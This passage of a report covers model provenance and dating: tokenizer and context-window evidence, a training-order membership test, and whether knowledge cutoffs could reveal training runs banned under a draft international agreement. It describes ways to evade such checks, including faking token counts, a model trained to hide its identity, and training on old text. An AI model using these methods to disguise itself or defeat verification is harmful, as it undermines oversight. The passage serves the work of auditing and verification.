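| Long, English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

Long prompts are essential because, on short ones, three unrelated models also had constant or nearly constant differences from Ox Alpha. With a wider range of prompts, the difference for one of them, Step-3.7-Flash, varied between 69 and 77. Before the reveal, other people had drawn a different conclusion from token evidence. The news item *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports a claim that the model used an OpenAI tokenizer, which had shifted speculation towards Microsoft.

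Comparing tokenizers also produces ties, because developers reuse a tokenizer across versions just as they reuse training data. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both had a constant difference of 75 from Ox Alpha. The settings from stage 1 pointed to GLM-5.3 rather than GLM-5.2.

The knowledge evidence in stage 3 came from asking the model about the launches of earlier AI models. Xi's tests suggested an earlier cutoff than expected. Xi also describes a separate community investigation, in which people sent more than 600 requests and concluded from the model's knowledge that it was based on the original GLM-5. The reveal confirmed the model's family but did not confirm that it was based on that version.

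Xi ranks knowledge boundaries below settings and tokenizers, partly because the settings identified the version line here and the knowledge boundary didn't. Xi also considers the knowledge tests noisy and prefers evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. An operator can train or instruct a model to avoid certain answers, but still has to count tokens to bill customers and list a context window so that they can use the service.

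The knowledge boundary may have pointed to GLM-5 because GLM-5.3-Flash inherited it from that model. According to Xi, GLM-5.3-Flash has an entirely new architecture, so Zhipu probably didn't make it just by training GLM-5's weights further. But Zhipu could have trained it largely on the text it had gathered for GLM-5, which would give the two models similar cutoffs even if they share no weights. Or the new model may have seen newer text, but too little of it to answer questions about recent launches. In either case, the test may have dated the model's knowledge correctly, and the mistake was to treat that date as identifying a particular version.

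The ranking rests on a single fully tested case, and settings can mislead too. Ox Alpha had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but Zhipu released it as GLM-5.3-Flash with a window of 1,310,720. Polaris Alpha, an earlier anonymous version of GPT-5.1, had a window of 262,144 tokens, while OpenAI lists 400,000 for GPT-5.1. The declared window of a third anonymous model, Big Pickle, was 200,000 tokens, which matched both GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Xi's audit of Big Pickle stopped there because the platform provided no usable token counts. Xi could still have used a quiz about dated events, which needs only the model's answers, to check whether its knowledge was consistent with either candidate.

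Operators can also fake token counts. Xi simulated a service that claimed to offer GLM-5.3 but ran a model from the Kimi family, and replaced the real counts with those GLM-5.3 would have produced. The tokenizer test accepted the false claim, but the model exposed the swap by identifying itself as Kimi when asked. A model trained to hide its name wouldn't have done so, but its knowledge of events might still have ended in the wrong month for GLM-5.3. Although a date ranks low as evidence of identity, it is useful here because an operator who fakes the settings and token counts doesn't automatically fake the date as well.

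Xi's ranking applies to models behind a web service. Leaked weights usually come with the tokenizer, so the investigator doesn't need to infer it from token counts. The context window may be just a number in a settings file that anyone can edit. The investigator can also compare the weights directly with those of public models, as the researchers did with Miqu.

### Matching a model to a record of its training order

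None of this evidence reliably separates a descendant of one training run from a model that someone else trained on similar text. Comparing answers can even give the wrong result. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more like each other than a fine-tuned model behaves like its parent. They developed a test that uses the order in which a model received its training text.

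Language models memorize some of each training text, and later training weakens the memory, so on average they retain slightly more of the most recent texts. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so each run has its own random order. If a suspect model tends to retain more of a text the later it came in a developer's run, the model almost certainly descends from that run.

This order doesn't depend on when people wrote the texts. After shuffling, an article from 2015 may come last and one from 2023 first. The test can therefore work where a cutoff can't, because two models trained on exactly the same text have the same cutoff but were trained on it in different orders.

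The test has three steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of its training texts and looks up when the model received each one.
2. The tester measures the log-probability that the suspect model assigns to each text.
3. The tester calculates the rank correlation, *ρ*, between the log-probabilities and the positions in the training order. A value of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that later texts are always more probable.

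The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, because some texts are naturally much easier to predict than others. A large sample makes up for this. With *n* texts, the strength of the evidence depends on

*t* = *ρ* × √( (*n* − 2) / (1 − *ρ*²) )

For a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 texts give a *t* of about 1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about one time in six. A million texts give a *t* of 10, which would happen by chance less than once in 10²² attempts. Kuditipudi and colleagues also subtract the log-probabilities of an unrelated model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. This reduces the number of texts needed about tenfold.

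They tried the test on about 40 models, with 1 to 12 billion weights each, that people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers have published the full training order. For all but six, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance (the *p*-value) was at most about 1 in 100 million. Three small Pythia models had the weakest results, and fine-tuning had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone could therefore hide a model's origin by damaging it, but this would make it less useful.

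The traces can also survive a lot of further training. After an OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, its correlation with the order of its first pass through the data was still detectable, with a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version that had trained on 2.3 trillion more, the *p*-value was below 10⁻⁴, but the test needed 256 million tokens of text to detect the correlation.

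A cutoff date can't distinguish Pythia models trained on the ordinary Pile from those trained on the deduplicated Pile, because the newest text in both is the same age. The test can help in such cases. Although pythia-2.8b-deduped is documented as trained on the deduplicated Pile, the test strongly suggests that it was trained on the ordinary one (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰). The model had apparently been mislabeled, even though researchers often use it to study how training works.

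The test might also identify a checkpoint within a single run. A checkpoint saved halfway through has not been trained on the texts from the second half, so their order should not affect it. A developer could look for the point in the record where the correlation disappears. If the developer had also logged the time of each training step, that point would have a calendar date, possibly accurate to the day. Kuditipudi and colleagues don't test this with a suspect model's probabilities, and the effect might be too weak to locate the point exactly.

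The test requires a training record, which few developers publish, so an outsider can run it only against open models such as Pythia and OLMo. Meta could have checked whether Miqu descended from Llama 2, and Mistral could have checked it against its own retraining run, but a journalist with the same file could have done neither. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia pages, so that others could verify a result.

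The suspect model is easier to deal with because the test needs only the probabilities the model assigns to given texts, not its weights. If a service returns only words, the tester can estimate the probabilities from its replies. Kuditipudi and colleagues got low *p*-values even when they used a single reply per prediction.

They also developed versions of the test for text alone, such as the posts of a suspected bot. One counts eight-token phrases that the text shares with the training data and checks whether they come mostly from late in the run. It needs at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most accounts post. The other repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model finds the text more probable than the retrained copies do. For an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median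 *p*-value of about 0.001, though the results varied widely because there were only two retrained copies. This version loses its power when somebody fine-tunes the model on more than a small amount of new text. In experiments with very small models, fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of training data was enough to cause this.

A positive result shows that a model descends from a particular run, but every other descendant of that run would also test positive. If DeepSeek ran the test on an anonymous model whose knowledge ended in July 2024, and V3-0324, R1-0528 and V3.1 all came from one pretraining run, the result would be positive for any of the three. To tell which one it was, DeepSeek would also need the order of the post-training data or a direct comparison with each version's weights.

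## Can a date expose training that a developer has not declared?

Some researchers want governments to ban the largest training runs, because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the ban.

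Suppose a ban like this takes effect on 1 March 2027. In November 2027, an anonymous model's weights appear online, and the model reliably describes unpredictable events up to July. Somebody must have trained it after the ban began, but this doesn't show that they broke the ban.

### What later knowledge proves

Lucky guesses are easy to rule out. In the news quiz by Pęzik and colleagues, a Polish model got full marks on 7.9% of questions about events after its cutoff. At that rate, a model with no knowledge of the events would get at least 15 of 50 questions right about once in 200,000 attempts, if lucky answers are independent.

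If a developer says that this file predates the ban, a result like that refutes the claim, but it doesn't show who did the later training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train them further, including a rival who wants the developer to look guilty. This is less of a worry when the model runs on the developer's own service, but then the investigator has to rule out web search and hidden text in the prompt.

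The July events also don't show when training started. A developer could have done most of the pretraining in January and February, when it was legal, and finished in August. An agreement therefore needs a rule for runs already in progress.

This evidence would be most useful under a rule that requires developers to declare every training run after a certain date, however small. A model's knowledge of later events would then be enough to expose an undeclared run, provided the investigator could show who was responsible. Under a ban on large runs, the investigator would also have to show how large the run was.

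### Eleven minutes or six years of computing

A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the rule counts only those.

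Updating a model of 24 billion weights with 20 billion new tokens takes 6 × (24 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) operations, or about 2.9 × 10²¹. Training the same model from scratch on 8 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴, or 400 times as many.

The draft agreement would also ban clusters outside monitored facilities if they are more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The last column below shows how long a 16-chip cluster would need if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (about 40% of its rated speed).

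| Training of a model with 24 billion weights | Tokens | Operations | Under the draft agreement | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training on a small set of examples | 30 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | Free | 11 minutes |
| Small update | 20 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | Free | 5 days |
| Larger update | 150 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | Needs approval | 39 days |
| New pretraining run | 8 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Nearly 6 years |

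Any of these could teach a model about July 2027. Even 30 million tokens is enough for more than 40,000 news articles of 700 tokens each. For a model of this size, the approval threshold is about 69 billion tokens and the ban starts at about 6.9 trillion. A model's knowledge of a few dozen events can't show whether its training passed either threshold.

Whether further training is allowed also depends on whether an agreement counts the computation used to train the original model. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times their limit. A few hours of further training would break the ban if those operations count, but would need no approval if they don't.

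### PLLuM, an update with no sign of later knowledge

In *PLLuM*, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) describe a family of Polish language models that six research institutions built with government funding. They collected about 140 billion tokens of mainly Polish text and used it to train a model with 7 billion weights from scratch. The model wrote grammatical Polish but often made things up, so they concentrated on continued pretraining of existing models, including several from Mistral and Meta.

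By the rule of six, and assuming one pass through the text, the model trained from scratch took about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. Updating Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with the same text took ten times as many. Under the draft agreement, the update would have needed approval, but not the new pretraining run. So an investigator who could tell that a model came from a new run still wouldn't know whether the run was large.

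The Polish model in the news quiz is a 24-billion-weight version of PLLuM, made by continued pretraining of Mistral Small 3.2. Kocoń and colleagues don't include it in their list of base models, so the amount of new text is uncertain. Its name marks it as non-commercial, and the Hugging Face page *PLLuM 12B base 2412* says the non-commercial models in an earlier release were trained on about 150 billion tokens of Polish text. If the 24-billion-weight version was trained on the same amount, its continued pretraining took about 2.2 × 10²² operations, enough to need approval.

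But the quiz found no sign that PLLuM knew about later events, and Pęzik and colleagues attribute its few full marks to guessing or scoring errors. The text added in the update may have been too old to cover those events. Kocoń and colleagues tested their first model on 5,000 articles from 2024 because these were published after their data collection ended. On the leaderboard by Pęzik and colleagues, the last drop for Mistral Small 3.2 comes in March 2024. If the 24-billion-parameter version used the same collection, the text in its update was older than the newest events Mistral Small already knew.

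The language may also matter, since the quiz covers British and American news and the update was mainly in Polish. Asking both models the same questions about Polish news would show whether the update added knowledge that the quiz didn't cover. Either way, a substantial update can apparently leave the quiz date unchanged, so an unchanged date doesn't rule out further training.

### Would broader knowledge reveal a new pretraining run?

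A model updated with some recent news might know only the headlines, while one trained from scratch on the whole web should also know about minor software releases, local elections and obscure research papers from the same months. So the breadth of a model's recent knowledge might show which kind of training it had.

One problem is that a model can learn about many events from little text. Suppose a model has to see 300 articles about an event to learn it reliably, at 700 tokens each. Ten thousand events would then take 2.1 billion tokens. Training a model with 24 billion weights on that text would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a thirtieth of the approval threshold. The figure of 300 is invented, but this update would need approval only if the true figure were more than thirty times as high. The news quiz also covers far fewer than ten thousand events.

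The best experimental evidence, from *TiC-LM*, is also discouraging. *TiC-LM* pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens of web pages from May 2013, then updated it with about 2.9 billion tokens for each of the next 113 months. It compared the updated models with seven models of the same size, trained from scratch with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

With a suitable training schedule and some older text in each update, the updated model had nearly as good perplexity across all months as the retrained series. Training the updated model took 440 billion tokens in total, compared with 1.16 trillion for the seven retrained models. An investigator comparing perplexity month by month might therefore be unable to tell an updated model from a new one.

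When the updates in *TiC-LM* included no older text, the model forgot much of what it had learned from earlier web pages. If an anonymous model does well on recent text but unusually poorly on older text, this suggests an update. If it does well on both, it may or may not have been updated. *TiC-LM* measured how well models predicted web pages, not whether they could answer questions about events. Its 113 small updates may also have different effects from one large update.

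Released models are harder to interpret because their developers don't publish enough about the training. The leaderboard by Pęzik and colleagues includes two versions of Mistral Small. The January 2025 version scores zero on events from every month between November 2023 and January 2024, while version 3.2 averages between 0.36 and 0.49 for those months. Mistral could have updated the earlier version or pretrained a new one. Another possibility is that the earlier version declined more questions, since it also scores lower on events from 2021 (0.51 against 0.66).

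Disagreement between dating methods doesn't prove undeclared training either. The verb-tense and Wikipedia methods give dates for OLMo2 that are years apart, even though both dates come from its original pretraining.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether breadth can distinguish a model trained from scratch from an older model updated with newer text. In a good experiment, researchers would train two models of the same size and design, one from scratch on text up to the end of 2026 and the other on text up to the end of 2025. They would then make several copies of the second model and update each with a different amount of text from 2026, from 1 billion to several hundred billion tokens. Only some updates would include older text.

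All the models would then answer the same questions about events from both years, from famous to obscure. The researchers could match the 2025 and 2026 events by the number of documents about each in the full collection. If the updated models knew the famous events of 2026 but did much worse than the new model on the obscure ones, breadth of knowledge would be useful evidence. Investigators who didn't know which model was which should classify them. The models would also need to be large enough to know obscure facts, which may rule out reusing *TiC-LM*'s models.

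Until someone does this, comparing weights, as researchers did with Miqu and Llama 2, is a better way to recognize an update. But it requires the parent model's weights, which the developer may never have released, and it doesn't show how much computation the update took.

How much a model's capability reveals about the size of its training run depends on when the training took place. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose the anonymous model performs as well as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2025. If its developer trained it in 2025, it probably took about as many. If the developer trained it in 2027, it might have needed only a ninth of that, about 3.3 × 10²³, which is below the ban's threshold. The model's knowledge of July 2027 doesn't establish which estimate applies,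 because most of the training could still have happened in 2025.

### A new model can have old knowledge

A large run after the ban date may still have produced a model with no knowledge after that date, because a developer can train a new model entirely on old text. Researchers have done so openly for other purposes. In 2026, researchers described the earliest DatedGPT model, whose training text is meant to end in 2013, and TypewriterLM, whose training text is meant to end in 1913. The earliest of the retrained models in *TiC-LM* was trained only on web pages collected in May 2013.

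These small models have old knowledge because of the data chosen to train them, not because of their size. A large developer could choose the same data. Its model would be less useful for recent topics, although a search engine could supply much of what was missing. An operator can also instruct a model to act as if it were an earlier year.

Excluding all later text is difficult, as the leak in TypewriterLM's data showed, so it is still worth testing the model on individual events from after the ban. But even if the model shows no knowledge of them, the developer may still have broken the ban.

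No choice of training data can make a model seem to have been trained later than it was, because a model can't reliably know about an unpredictable event before it happens. A well-designed test will therefore miss some late training but will rarely indicate late training that didn't occur.

Later knowledge is still not good evidence of a banned run, because ordinary updates remain legal and may be common. Suppose that 10% of new models come from banned runs, and that half of these are trained only on old text. The other half will know about events after the ban. Suppose that 80% of legal models also know about such events because of small updates. Among all models with later knowledge, the share from banned runs is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.72), or about 6.5%. With these invented figures, finding later knowledge lowers the probability of a banned run from 10% to about 6.5%.

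### Proposals for checking compliance

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips, data centres and people. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, none of which tests what a finished model knows. They include satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, whistleblowers and chips that report unauthorized use. The closest method to examining a model is inspecting its developer, which could include interviews, audits of documents and training records, and perhaps a review of the code.

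*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses tests on finished models, mainly to measure capabilities or other properties. A central difficulty is making sure that inspectors receive the right model, so Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights under test match those used in training or deployment. To detect large training runs, they propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors rerun part of the declared work and check that too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited run. The report's executive summary doesn't mention dating a model by its knowledge.

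*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. One aim is to confirm that developers produced their declared models in the way they claim. The paper's summary doesn't mention dating a model's training from its knowledge cutoff.

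These proposals do not recommend dating, so its possible role in such a system has to be inferred from the evidence about dating. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give early and reliable warnings. Dating cannot give early warnings, because inspectors cannot test a model until it exists and they have access to it. It is also unreliable at detecting violations, because a developer can train on old text. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six layers, and dating probably belongs in the same category.

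Inspectors could use the date as a supplement, to check part of a developer's declaration. If the developer says that all training ended in February 2027 and its model knows about events from that July, the declaration is wrong. Inspectors could then ask for the chip records from 1 March until the model appeared. Those records can show the size of the run, which the date can't. Five days on 16 chips would fit a small update, while the 8-trillion-token run in the table would take about 370 H100 chips three months.

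A cluster of 370 chips is also well below the scale that Baker and colleagues concentrate on, which is thousands of chips used for several months. A run could therefore break the draft agreement's limit and still be too small for their system to target. If the resulting model leaked, its knowledge of recent events might be the first sign that somebody had trained it after the ban.
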